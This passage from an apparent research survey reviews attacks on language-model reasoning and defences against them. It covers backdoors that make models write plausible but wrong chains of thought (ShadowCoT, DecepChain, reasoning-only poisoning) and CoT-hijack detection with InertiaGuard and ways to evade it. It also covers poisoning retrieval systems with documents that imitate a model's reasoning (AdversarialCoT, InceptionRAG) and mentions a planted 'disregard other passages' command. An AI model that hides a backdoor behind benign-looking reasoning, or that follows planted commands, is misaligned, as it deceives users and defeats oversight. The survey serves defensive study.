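| Nemotron-32B, HMMT25 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |

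Filtering recovered most or all of the loss on GPQA. On the competition problems, rewriting worked better for two of the three models. Filtering may work because the model writes its plan before the draft can influence it. Both methods at least double the computation, and they rarely beat the results in the first column, which the user can get without extra computation by discarding the draft. They make sense only when the draft might be right or contain useful work.

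The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to reject wrong drafts and start over. In half of the 80,000 training examples, the draft was correct, and the model confirmed it and reused its answer. In the other half, the draft was wrong, and the researchers joined a passage rejecting it to a solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written without seeing any draft. After training, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME24, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME25. On the two HMMT sets it rose by about six points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points on the same four tests, far less than Li and Goyal had achieved against detours in smaller models.

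Fallback training made the model much worse at using correct drafts. Given a correct draft, the original model solved 73.1% of the AIME24 problems and the retrained one 50.6%, about what it could solve with no draft. The training also did no better than a simple change to the prompt. On all four competition sets, the original model given a wrong draft and no instruction to check it scored at least as high as the retrained model given the instruction, and on AIME25 it scored more than twice as high.

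## Backdoors trained into a model whose reasoning still reads well (2025 to 2026)

In those experiments, somebody had to supply the wrong reasoning each time. An attacker who controls a model's training can make the model produce that reasoning itself. The attacker either adds poisoned examples to a training set or trains a model privately and publishes it. The model then behaves normally until a question contains the trigger. A suspicious user could find BadChain's false step in the prompt's worked examples, but when the backdoor is in the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the user sees only a question, some reasoning and an answer.

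In their survey, Hu and colleagues distinguish backdoors that make a model skip its reasoning from those that corrupt it. Corruption is harder for a user to notice because no reasoning is missing. Hu and colleagues also note that these attacks require a lot of computation as well as access to training data.

### ShadowCoT

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowCoT*, planted a backdoor by changing only about 0.15% of a model's parameters. They found the attention heads (parts of the network that control which earlier words influence the next one) that respond most strongly to a task's key symbols, such as mathematical operators. They then trained a second set of values for those heads on reasoning that contains a small mistake and ends in the matching wrong answer. A separate program compares each question with the trigger phrase and switches to the second set if the two are similar enough.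 Other added components push the model's activations and word choices towards the wrong answer, more strongly as the text gets longer.

The ShadowCoT paper tested its attack on four open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using arithmetic, algebra, formal proofs and commonsense questions. The highest success rate was 94.4%, for Mistral-7B on algebra. Across four pairings of model and task, ShadowCoT averaged 91.2%, against 80.1% for BadChain and 84.9% for DarkMind, the attack on customised chatbots. Any wrong final answer counted as a success, so these rates include ordinary mistakes. Without the trigger, Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.8%. Three automatic detectors flagged an average of 11.7% of ShadowCoT's outputs and 42.3% of BadChain's.

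These results warrant some caution. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to include ShadowCoT in their comparison in *DecepChain* but could not reproduce it, because Zhao and colleagues had released neither code nor data. The unmodified Mistral-7B supposedly solved 92.1% of GSM8K problems, which is surprising for such a small model because Xiang and colleagues measured 91.2% for GPT-4. The attack also seems to require the victim to run the attacker's switching program along with the model, which makes it closer to tampered software than to poisoned training data.

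### Poisoning only the thoughts

In September 2025, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues tried a stealthier approach in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. They poisoned only the reasoning in the training data and left the questions and answers unchanged. An answer is easy to check against its question, but a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens and often contains false starts, so another error is easy to miss.

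Each poisoned example begins with a few sentences of ordinary work on one problem. It continues with a claim that this problem is equivalent to another one, complete reasoning about the other problem, and then the right answer to the original problem. The attack adds no trigger phrase because the problem itself acts as the trigger, however the user words it.

The main experiment used four problems. In each, the model had to find the remainder when a large product is divided by 1,000. The four products were x factorial and the products of the first x Fibonacci, Lucas and Mersenne numbers. Separate training examples taught the model to go from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. A model that combined all three steps would answer a factorial question with reasoning about Mersenne numbers, although no training example did so.

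The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 to 210 poisoned ones. They tested it on 100 new questions about each problem. A chain of thought counted as diverted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer counted as poisoned if it addressed a problem other than the one in the question.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training data (%) | Thoughts diverted (%) | Answers poisoned (%) | Answers correct (%) |
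|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.0 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 67.0 |
| 120 | 10.7 | 30.8 | 4.5 | 66.0 |
| 150 | 13.0 | 58.0 | 11.8 | 67.5 |
| 210 | 17.4 | 63.8 | 14.0 | 68.0 |

With 210 poisoned examples, nearly two thirds of the model's thoughts were diverted, but only one answer in seven was poisoned. Excluding the Mersenne questions, which training had not linked to anything further, 85% of thoughts were diverted. Rates were lower on two sets of programming problems, with 41.3% and 35.8% of thoughts diverted and 9.3% and 8.3% of answers poisoned. The model seldom combined links, and at most 3% of factorial questions ended in reasoning about Mersenne numbers.

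Accuracy understates the damage. When x is 15 or more, the factorial and the Fibonacci product both leave a remainder of 0, so a model that solves the wrong problem still gets the right answer.

### Why the false step rarely reached the answer

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model notices the false link and corrects itself. This happened, but the model openly discussed the mismatch in only 17 of 680 chains. In one of those, it alternated between reading the question as about factorials and as about Fibonacci numbers, suggested that a translation from Chinese might have caused the mismatch, and then solved the wrong problem.

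The other explanation is that the model's reasoning and its answer are partly separate. A reasoning model writes one special marker before its thoughts and another before its answer. After the second marker, the poisoned model usually returned to the original problem as if the detour had not happened. When it wrote extra markers by mistake, its reasoning could change direction at each one. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate the false link with the first marker and correct work with the second.

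They tested this by training the model to associate a marker of their own with diverted reasoning and placing that marker at the start of the answer. Poisoned answers rose from 14.0% to 19.3%. In another test, they also changed the final answers in the poisoned examples for the last of the three links. The model then gave poisoned answers to 84% of questions about that link, while the rate for the other two still averaged 14%.

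The 84% result suggests a simpler cause for the low rate of poisoned answers than the emergent robustness from reasoning that Foerster and colleagues describe. Each poisoned example showed the model a detour followed by the right answer, which in effect trained it to ignore the detour, as the researchers acknowledge. An attacker can avoid this problem by also poisoning the answers, as ShadowCoT and DecepChain did, but gives up some stealth.

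### DecepChain

Shen and colleagues trained small models on the models' own wrong solutions, paired with a trigger. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers with the trigger and right answers without it, and that also checked that the text was still in a normal format.

A backdoored Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters solved 89.3% of ordinary GSM8K problems, compared with 90.8% for a version trained without the backdoor. It got every problem wrong when the trigger was present. A backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 72.4% of ordinary problems from MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but only 10.5% when they contained the trigger.

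DecepChain's trigger was a short everyday question at the end of the prompt, and similar wordings worked about as well. Moving it to the middle of the prompt reduced the smaller model's rate of wrong answers on MATH500 from 89.5% to 65.7%, so the attack depends on position, though less than BadChain did on GSM8K. The effect was also weaker outside mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the trigger lowered accuracy by 9% to 35%, depending on the model.

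### How far people trusted the reasoning

Shen and colleagues recruited 15 people with degrees in engineering, mathematics or related subjects to test whether the false reasoning looked convincing. They drew 240 questions from six sets of mathematics problems and collected three responses to each, one from an honestly trained model, one from BadChain and one from DecepChain. Each person saw 150 of the 720 responses and had 30 seconds to mark each one "Trust" or "Don't Trust", though the on-screen instructions gave the limit as 20. Five other people later repeated the task with three minutes per response. The table shows the share of responses people trusted.

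| Problem set | Honest, 30 s (%) | BadChain, 30 s (%) | DecepChain, 30 s (%) | Honest, 3 min (%) | BadChain, 3 min (%) | DecepChain, 3 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 53.9 | 96.2 |
| MATH500 | 87.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 | 95.0 | 65.0 | 95.0 |
| Minerva | 89.8 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 92.6 |
| AMC23 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| AIME24 | 77.2 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
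| OlympiadBench | 86.7 | 45.0 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 66.9 | 82.9 |

Given 30 seconds, people trusted on average 86% of the honest responses, 72% of DecepChain's and 48% of BadChain's. Shen and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell DecepChain's reasoning from honest reasoning. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, since people trusted honest reasoning more often on five of the six problem sets. Given three minutes, the gap between honest and DecepChain responses nearly disappeared, with averages of 88% and 86%. However, only five people took part, and the results for individual problem sets varied a lot.

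People were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, not to read line by line, and to trust clear, sensible reasoning even if it led to a wrong number. The scores therefore measure how sensible the reasoning looks at a glance, not whether someone looking for the error would find it. On AIME24, even the honestly trained models solved only about 13% of the problems, so people were mostly comparing one kind of wrong solution with another.

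BadChain's low scores support the view that readers notice its inserted step, which often appeared next to the odd trigger phrase. But BadChain's demonstrations also made these small models perform worse in general. They lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary MATH500 problems from 73.0% to 24.4%, so readers may have distrusted some responses because the rest of the reasoning was poor.

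Language models also rated most of DecepChain's false reasoning as plausible. GPT-4o-mini accepted an average of 90% of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter DecepChain model, compared with 41% for BadChain, and the stronger GPT-5 accepted 88% of DecepChain's. Shen and colleagues' prompt told the judge that small errors were acceptable, but removing that sentence changed no score by more than about seven points. They published no scores from these judges for honest reasoning, so the results don't show how DecepChain's plausibility compares with that of honest text.

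Shen and colleagues say this reasoning looks natural because of the training data. A model's own mistakes already have the same style and layout as its correct solutions, so nobody has to invent a convincing error.

### How coherent reasoning can lead to a wrong answer

A chain of thought is coherent if each line seems to follow from the ones before. The answer given with a coherent chain can still be wrong if the chain starts from a false claim or contains a false step, or if the answer doesn't come from the chain.

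| What goes wrong | In the egg problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps start from a false premise | "Two eggs broke, so 8 are left, and 8 × 3 = 24" | Checking the premise against the question or its source |
| One plausible step is false | "10 − 1 = 9, and 9 × 3 = 26" | Redoing every step |
| The reasoning is written to fit an answer already favoured | A model inclined towards 30 argues that the farmer can still sell the broken egg | Asking again without whatever favoured that answer |
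| The reasoning does not determine the answer | The working reaches 27, but the answer is 24 | Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes |

Planted passages often lead a model to reason validly from a false premise, and the thoughts in Foerster and colleagues' experiment did too. Once the model had accepted that a factorial problem was really a Fibonacci problem, much of its work on the Fibonacci problem was genuine. Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true, so a model that is better at the later steps may reach the wrong conclusion more reliably.

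A single false step is hard to find among correct ones. If each step in a 20-step chain has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If exactly one step is wrong, a reader who checks five at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. Many of DecepChain's training examples contained errors of this kind, such as small miscalculations, and people with 30 seconds per response had little chance of finding them.

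Sometimes a model leans towards an answer before it writes any reasoning, as in Turpin's experiments with hints. Let h stand for whatever influences the model, such as a hint or a trigger, q for the question, c for a chain of thought and a for an answer. Then

p(a | q, h) = Σ_c p(c | q, h) × p(a | q, h, c)

The influence can change the first factor on the right, the probability of writing each possible chain. Most questions allow several defensible lines of argument, and the influence makes the model more likely to write one that ends in the favoured answer. The reader sees only the chain the model wrote and cannot know which chains it would have written without the influence.

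DecepChain may work partly this way. The model might make an error that happens to lead to a wrong answer, or it might first settle on being wrong and then write an error to get there. Shen and colleagues examined only the models' inputs and outputs, which they acknowledge cannot settle the question.

The influence can also change the second factor, so that the same chain leads to a different answer. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, the corrupted reasoning usually did not affect the answer, which protected the user. But Zhao and colleagues found that a triggered model sometimes gave a wrong answer even though every step of its reasoning matched the correct solution, especially on simpler problems such as those in GSM8K. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that backdoors can produce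 an attacker's chosen answer while the written reasoning appears benign.

### Screening reasoning for inconsistencies

Shen and colleagues tried a defence called Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks the model whether its reasoning conflicts with its answer. On GSM8K, it flagged 30.9% of DecepChain's triggered responses and 23.7% of its ordinary ones. On AMC23, it flagged fewer triggered responses (6.0%) than ordinary ones (8.5%). The triggered responses contain few contradictions to detect, because the wrong answer follows from the wrong reasoning.

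Foerster and colleagues applied a similar check to training data before training. They had DeepSeek-R1 read complete examples and flag breaks in the logic. It flagged 98.6% of the poisoned examples about factorials and similar products, but only 63.8% and 66.8% of those in the two programming sets. It also flagged 43.9% of ordinary examples, because useful reasoning often contains errors and detours.

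If a developer ran this filter on 1,000 ordinary examples and 210 poisoned ones from the first programming set, discarding everything it flagged would remove about 440 good examples and leave about 76 poisoned ones. The poisoned share would fall only from 17% to 12%. In the factorial experiment, 60 poisoned examples among 1,000 ordinary ones were enough to divert a tenth of the thoughts. The filter would do much better against the factorial examples, leaving about three, but it would still remove the same number of good ones. It also took around 45 seconds per example, which is practical for a thousand examples but not for millions.

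### Critical-CoT

Truong and Le's method, Critical-CoT, retrains a model that may have been attacked. In half of the training examples, the model points out a suspicious phrase or step, says it will ignore it, and then solves the problem normally. The other half are clean. A second round of training uses pairs of better and worse replies to teach the model to ignore real triggers without raising an alarm over ordinary questions. About 1,000 examples were enough.

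The defence was tested on models with a trained-in backdoor that added false steps like BadChain's. The false step appeared in 84% to 99% of triggered responses without the defence, depending on the model, and in less than 1% with it. The results against BadChain's poisoned demonstrations were similar.

After the first round of training alone, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. After both rounds, it wrongly flagged 1.0% of them, and its accuracy was 91.7%.

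Critical-CoT removes the false step but doesn't repair other damage from the attacker's training. That training had reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems to 74.4%, and the defended model solved 72.4% of problems containing the trigger. The attack had damaged Qwen3-14B less, and with the defense it solved 91.7% of the triggered problems.

The method is also meant for triggers that look out of place. Truong and Le did not study triggers based on a topic or meaning, so a backdoor like Foerster and colleagues', where the problem itself is the trigger, might well get past the defence. Truong and Le describe the two triggers in their tests as unseen during training, but both appear among their examples of training triggers, so the results are weak evidence that the defence works on unfamiliar ones.

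Nobody has tested Critical-CoT against DecepChain. Critical-CoT's training triggers include the everyday question DecepChain uses, which should help. But when Shen and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by training the model on 500 triggered problems with correct solutions, the model still got 99.3% of triggered GSM8K problems wrong. Unlike that training, Critical-CoT teaches the model to name the trigger, which may or may not be enough.

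### Following the answer as the model reasons

Multimodal reasoning models, which work with images as well as text, can also have backdoors. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the trigger is a mark or pattern in the image. The model often begins by describing the image correctly and reasoning towards the right answer. It then switches to justifying the attacker's answer, in words that resemble ordinary self-correction.

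Their detector, InertiaGuard, tracks how the model's preferred answer changes. At the end of each sentence, it adds a cue that makes the model answer immediately and records the probability of each multiple-choice option. For the passage between sentences i and j, it calculates

belief inertia = H − B

H adds up the entropy of each token in the passage, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next. B measures how far the answer probabilities moved:

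B = D_KL(p_j ‖ p_i) = Σ_o p_j(o) ln(p_j(o) / p_i(o))

Here p_i(o) and p_j(o) are the probabilities of option o before and after the passage. If there are two options and the model goes from 99% confidence in one to 99% confidence in the other, B is about 4.5. If the model took 40 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 to switch, H is 12 and the belief inertia is 7.5. If it instead switched by writing a memorised turn with a total entropy of 1, the belief inertia is −3.5.

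A predictable passage should not change a well-informed belief, because a model that is almost certain to write the passage should already have taken it into account. If the belief before a passage equals the average of the beliefs that would follow each passage the model might write, then a passage with probability P can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 1/P. Under this assumption, B cannot exceed H when the model always picks the most likely token. A backdoor breaks this pattern because the model is nearly certain to make the turn, but the answer it gives just before the turn doesn't reflect it.

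Real models satisfy the assumption only roughly, so InertiaGuard sets its alarm threshold using 50 clean responses from the same model and task. It avoids false alarms from routine steps such as arithmetic by checking only passages that contain a word strongly dependent on the image. It identifies these words by replacing the image with a black frame.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four backdoors. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, InertiaGuard caught an average of 97.2% of successful attacks on two familiar sets of questions and 89.5% on two others. It scored a randomly chosen hijacked response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 99.3% of the time on the familiar sets and 97.9% on the others.

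Reading the reasoning was much less effective. At the same false-alarm target, a language model that read the question and the chain of thought caught an average of 56% of attacks on the familiar sets and 10% on the others. A model that could also see the image caught 91% and 35%.

The researchers also designed attacks to evade the detector, InertiaGuard. The most effective one shifted the answer through several small nudges instead of one sharp turn, but InertiaGuard still caught 78.4% of these attacks. Making the wording of the turn less predictable hardly helped the attacker, and InertiaGuard caught 96.3% of those attacks.

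InertiaGuard needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Most of the questions were multiple-choice. The detector caught fewer attacks on open-ended questions at low false-alarm rates, because the model tended to spread probability over several wrong answers. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be a burden in everyday use, where attacks are rare.

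The method depends on the model switching from a confident right answer to a wrong one. DecepChain's models work from text alone and can make an error at any point, including the first line, so they may never have a confident right answer for the backdoor to change.

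## Retrieved documents written to look like the model's own reasoning (2025 to 2026)

Planting a document takes far less access than training a backdoor into a model. But in 2025, researchers found that planted documents that simply command the model to give a certain answer worked only half as often on a small reasoning model as on a standard model of the same size. They then tried documents that argue for a false answer in the style of a model's own chain of thought.

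### Planted commands and longer reasoning

Longer reasoning can help a model ignore planted commands if its prompt tells it to ignore them. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models texts containing an unrelated instruction and varied how long the models could think. QwQ-32B ignored the instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. More thinking gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply that rule.

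The planted instruction still appeared in the models' chains of thought. When Wu and colleagues checked these instead of the answers, about 90% of R1-Qwen-14B's chains were free of planted material at 100 tokens, but under 20% were free of it at 16,000 tokens.

Comparisons between reasoning models and other models gave mixed results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that injected commands succeeded somewhat less often against reasoning models (58.2%) than against others (67.4%). *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports no advantage for reasoning models when the command was hidden in outside text. When the command came directly from the user, it succeeded nearly twice as often against reasoning models as against others.

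### False claims presented as a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) reported a much larger drop between two 7-billion-parameter models, the standard Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A planted command to disregard the other passages succeeded on 65% of questions with the standard model and 32% with the distilled one. The prompt only asked the model to answer from the retrieved passages, so the distilled model's resistance did not depend on a warning like the one Wu and colleagues used.

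False stories in the style of PoisonedRAG held up better, succeeding on 58% of questions with the standard model and 51% with the distilled one. This may be because a reasoning model compares the evidence in its passages before answering. It would then have a reason to discard a bare command, which offers no evidence, but a false story looks like evidence.

Song and colleagues then looked at how the target system reasoned about retrieved passages. It usually went through them in turn, compared the support for each possible answer and drew a conclusion, using similar linking phrases each time. For each target question, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write a chain of thought in this form that argued for the false answer, then planted it in the database as a document. For the egg problem, the planted reasoning might compare a report that one egg broke with another that two did, settle on two,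 and conclude that the farmer earned 24 dollars.

The researchers hypothesized that a model might mistake such a document for its own earlier thinking and follow it. Unlike the altered chains of thought in earlier experiments, the document appears among the retrieved passages, and only its style suggests that the model wrote it.

The new documents succeeded on 61% of questions with the distilled model and 56% with the standard one. Song and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis. But they used only 100 questions, all from MS-MARCO, so chance could easily explain both the 5-point gap between the models and the new attack's 10-point lead over false stories on the distilled model. The success rate for planted commands halved, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance.

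Three people also rated ten successful cases of each attack. They judged the model's reasoning credible in 83% of cases with the new documents, 80% with ordinary false stories and 13% with planted commands, which tended to leave visible signs in the reasoning. The new style therefore made little difference to how credible the reasoning seemed compared with ordinary false stories.

The researchers repeated the comparison on distilled models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The new attack remained the most effective at every size, but all the attacks did worse as the models got larger.

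### AdversarialCoT

The same group developed the idea further in *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the information retrieval conference SIGIR in July 2026. They planted one document per question and revised it according to how the target model responded.

The attacker first asks the target system a few questions and notes how its reasoning begins, moves between pieces of evidence and reaches a conclusion. A second language model, Kimi K2 in the experiments, then writes a document that follows this pattern and supports a false answer. The attacker plants the document where the system can retrieve it, asks the target question and reads the system's answer, its reasoning and the list of passages it retrieved.

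If the system did not fetch the document, Kimi K2 rewrites it to match the question better. If the system fetched it but gave another answer, Kimi K2 looks for the evidence behind the target model's answer, adds an argument against that evidence and imitates the target model's style more closely. The process stops when the attack succeeds or after three rounds.

The researchers measured the two stages separately:

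overall success rate = retrieval rate × success rate once retrieved

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both happen. The second rate is conditional because it counts only the questions for which the system retrieved the planted document. For Qwen3 on MS-MARCO, the system retrieved 91% of the revised documents, and 78.0% of those led to the false answer, so the attack succeeded on 0.91 × 0.780 = 71% of questions. The formula assumes that a document has no effect unless the system retrieves it.

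The table gives results for three large reasoning models on 100 questions from each collection, with five retrieved passages per question. Song and colleagues checked every final answer by hand, which avoided the overcounting in PoisonedRAG's results.

| Model | Questions | First draft, overall success (%) | Revised, retrieved (%) | Revised, success once retrieved (%) | Revised, overall success (%) |
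|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MS-MARCO | 35 | 90 | 74.4 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Natural Questions | 28 | 99 | 66.7 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | HotpotQA | 39 | 94 | 79.8 | 75 |
| Qwen3 | MS-MARCO | 40 | 91 | 78.0 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | Natural Questions | 34 | 95 | 77.9 | 74 |
| Qwen3 | HotpotQA | 47 | 97 | 82.5 | 80 |
| GLM4.5 | MS-MARCO | 29 | 92 | 56.5 | 52 |
| GLM4.5 | Natural Questions | 21 | 97 | 53.6 | 52 |
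| GLM4.5 | HotpotQA | 39 | 96 | 74.0 | 71 |

The paper reports an overall rate of 59% for GLM4.5 on MS-MARCO, but this conflicts with its formula. The system fetched 92 documents, and 56.5% of 92 is 52, so the table gives 52% instead.

### How much the revisions contributed

First drafts already followed the general pattern of the target's reasoning, but they succeeded on fewer than half of the questions with every model. Revision roughly doubled the success rate in most cases. On Natural Questions with DeepSeek-R1, the system already retrieved 91% of the first drafts, so better retrieval could add little. Most of the gain came from the success rate among retrieved documents, which rose from 30.8% to 66.7%. On MS-MARCO, revision improved both rates. With Qwen3, the retrieval rate rose from 76% to 91% and the success rate among retrieved documents rose from 52.6% to 78.0%.

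Some of this improvement may come from having more attempts. An attacker who writes a first draft and three revisions has up to four chances, stopping at the first success. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, at least one of the four would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. That is more than the 71% measured for Qwen3 on MS-MARCO. Real attempts are not independent, because some questions are harder to attack than others, so the calculation does not show that the feedback was useless. Measuring its value would require comparing the revisions with the same number of fresh drafts written without feedback.

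The gains also shrank with each round, while the work required grew quickly because each round adds another exchange with the system and a longer history for the attacking model to read. Song and colleagues consider this work manageable for an attacker with a few valuable targets.

### Do models take the document for their own thinking?

AdversarialCoT was also tested on the two 7-billion-parameter models from 2025.

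| Planted document | Standard model, overall success (%) | Distilled model, overall success (%) | Standard model, success once retrieved (%) | Distilled model, success once retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer in one sentence | 32 | 24 | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| Simple command | 34 | 25 | 34.3 | 25.3 |
| Command to disregard other passages | 65 | 32 | 68.4 | 33.7 |
| False story (PoisonedRAG) | 58 | 51 | 58.6 | 51.5 |
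| AdversarialCoT, first draft | 53 | 56 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| AdversarialCoT, revised | 72 | 74 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

Only AdversarialCoT went through revision, so its first drafts are a fairer comparison with the other attacks than the much stronger results in the bottom row. The first drafts succeeded slightly less often than false stories on the standard model and slightly more often on the distilled one. They were less likely to be retrieved (74%, against 99% for the false stories), perhaps because phrases about the reasoning process have little to do with the question. Once retrieved, they were more persuasive than the false stories on both models.

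The figures for the four older attacks are identical to those in the May 2025 paper, so Song and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. For the 2025 paper, they chose questions with definite answers that the systems could normally find, but they describe the 2026 questions as a random sample. If the two sets differ, the comparison between attacks is less reliable.

The distilled model resisted commands much better than the standard model, but it was no better at resisting documents shaped like reasoning. This doesn't show that it mistook those documents for its own thoughts, because the standard model has no separate thinking stage and was misled about as often. The revised documents succeeded on 72 questions with one model and 74 with the other. An explanation that applies to both models seems more likely. These documents give reasons and address contrary evidence, which could make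 them persuasive whoever appears to have written them. CorruptRAG's passages also addressed the contrary evidence, by calling it outdated, and they didn't imitate a chain of thought.

The revisions also change style and content together, so either the closer imitation or the new argument could explain why a rewritten document succeeds. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would present the same claims and arguments in ordinary encyclopedia prose.

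There is some separate evidence for the hypothesis. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that whether a model's internal activations represent text as its own reasoning depends mainly on the text's style, even when the text is labeled as coming from someone else. This makes it plausible that a model could mistake a planted document for its own thinking. The paper did not study false facts in retrieved passages, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

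### Documents written for one model and used against another

A document that works by imitating a particular model's reasoning should do worse against other models. Song and colleagues tested this by taking documents revised against one model and giving them to the other two. The table shows the percentage change in success rate.

| Written against | Used against | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
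|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | −6 | +9 | −42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GLM4.5 | −31 | −37 | −56 |
| Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | −42 | −49 | −58 |
| Qwen3 | GLM4.5 | −31 | −43 | −65 |
| GLM4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | −20 | −30 | −35 |
| GLM4.5 | Qwen3 | +19 | +18 | −19 |

Most documents lost effectiveness on other models, which Song and colleagues attribute to each model having its own weaknesses. But documents written against GLM4.5, the most resistant of the three models, worked better on Qwen3 than on GLM4.5 in two of the three collections. Those written against Qwen3, the most susceptible, lost between 31% and 65% on the other models. This suggests that a document good enough to mislead a resistant model will often mislead a weaker one too, whatever style it imitates. Some loss is also to be expected because the attacker stops revising at the first success. A document that succeeded partly by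 luck would probably do worse on a second attempt, even against the same model.

### What the attacker has to see

Song and colleagues call their attacker "black-box" because it has no access to the parameters of the retriever or the language model. But after each attempt, it reads the model's reasoning and learns which documents the system retrieved. Wu and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide the full chain of thought, although attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of it. An attacker who saw only the answer would know that a document had failed but might not know which evidence had outweighed it.

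The attacker also has to replace the planted document between rounds. This is easy in a laboratory database, but on the web the attacker would have to wait for a search engine to index each new version. Testing on a private copy of the target system would avoid the wait, but the results in the table above suggest that a copy based on a different model would often predict the target's behavior poorly.

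Each document targets only one question. With 100 questions per collection, an overall success rate of 71% has a margin of error of about nine points. That is precise enough to show that the attack often works, but not to rank models only a few points apart.

### Letting the model deduce the false claim

A document written to look like reasoning still states its false conclusion, so a reader or filter can find the claim in one place. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, 2026) splits the false claim across several passages, none of which states it. When the system retrieves them together, the model combines them and deduces the claim. In the egg problem, one passage might say that the farmer dropped a carton, and another that each carton held two eggs. A model that connects them would conclude that two eggs broke.

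Zhang concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to this attack. A model that can't combine facts from several passages would not reach the false conclusion. His proposed defence, HODOR, isolates documents from one another to break the false chain of deduction. Like reading documents separately in RobustRAG, this isolation could lower accuracy on questions that require facts from several documents.

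### Chain-of-defensive-thought

*Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025) describes a way to prompt a model to check its evidence before answering. The prompt contains numbered retrieved passages and worked examples in which the model lists the relevant passages, picks the most reliable of those, and answers using only the ones it picked. The method requires no training, so it also works with models available only through an API.

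The researchers tested 18 models on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealTime QA, a set of questions about current events. Each model received ten passages found through Google, and they replaced the last one with either a planted command or a PoisonedRAG passage. The defence helped most against commands. On Natural Questions, a command reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 60% to 3% with an ordinary prompt. With the defence, accuracy under the same attack was 50%.

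The defence helped less against false passages than against planted commands. *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same experiments, reports averages across all models and both sets of questions. Under planted commands, the defence raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and lowered the attack's success rate by 27.3 points. Under false passages, it raised accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered the success rate by 12.5 points. Accuracy without an attack rose by 1.3 points, so the defence had little drawback apart from a longer prompt and answer.

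The table shows how five of the models did on RealTime QA when one of the ten passages was false.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Accuracy with the defence (%) | Attack success, ordinary prompt (%) | Attack success with the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 55 | 47 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 63 | 41 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64 | 70 | 31 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 62 | 65 | 22 |
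| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 44 | 59 | 42 |

With the defence, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy and the attack's success rate against it both rose, and they add up to more than 100%. As in the PoisonedRAG tests, the scoring program checked only whether a response mentioned an answer, so a response that mentioned both answers counted as both correct and a successful attack.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the written checks. Both prompts had worked examples, but only the defensive prompt's included irrelevant and unreliable passages. Including such passages may help on its own, as a demonstration with an irrelevant sentence did in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

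Wang and colleagues suggest that the defence may work better as models improve at reasoning. With the defence in place, the worse of the two attacks lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 22 points for GPT-3.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. The drop was also smaller for newer Claude, Llama and Mistral models than for their predecessors. For Qwen models, however, it grew from 4 points for Qwen2-7B to 21 for Qwen2.5-7B.

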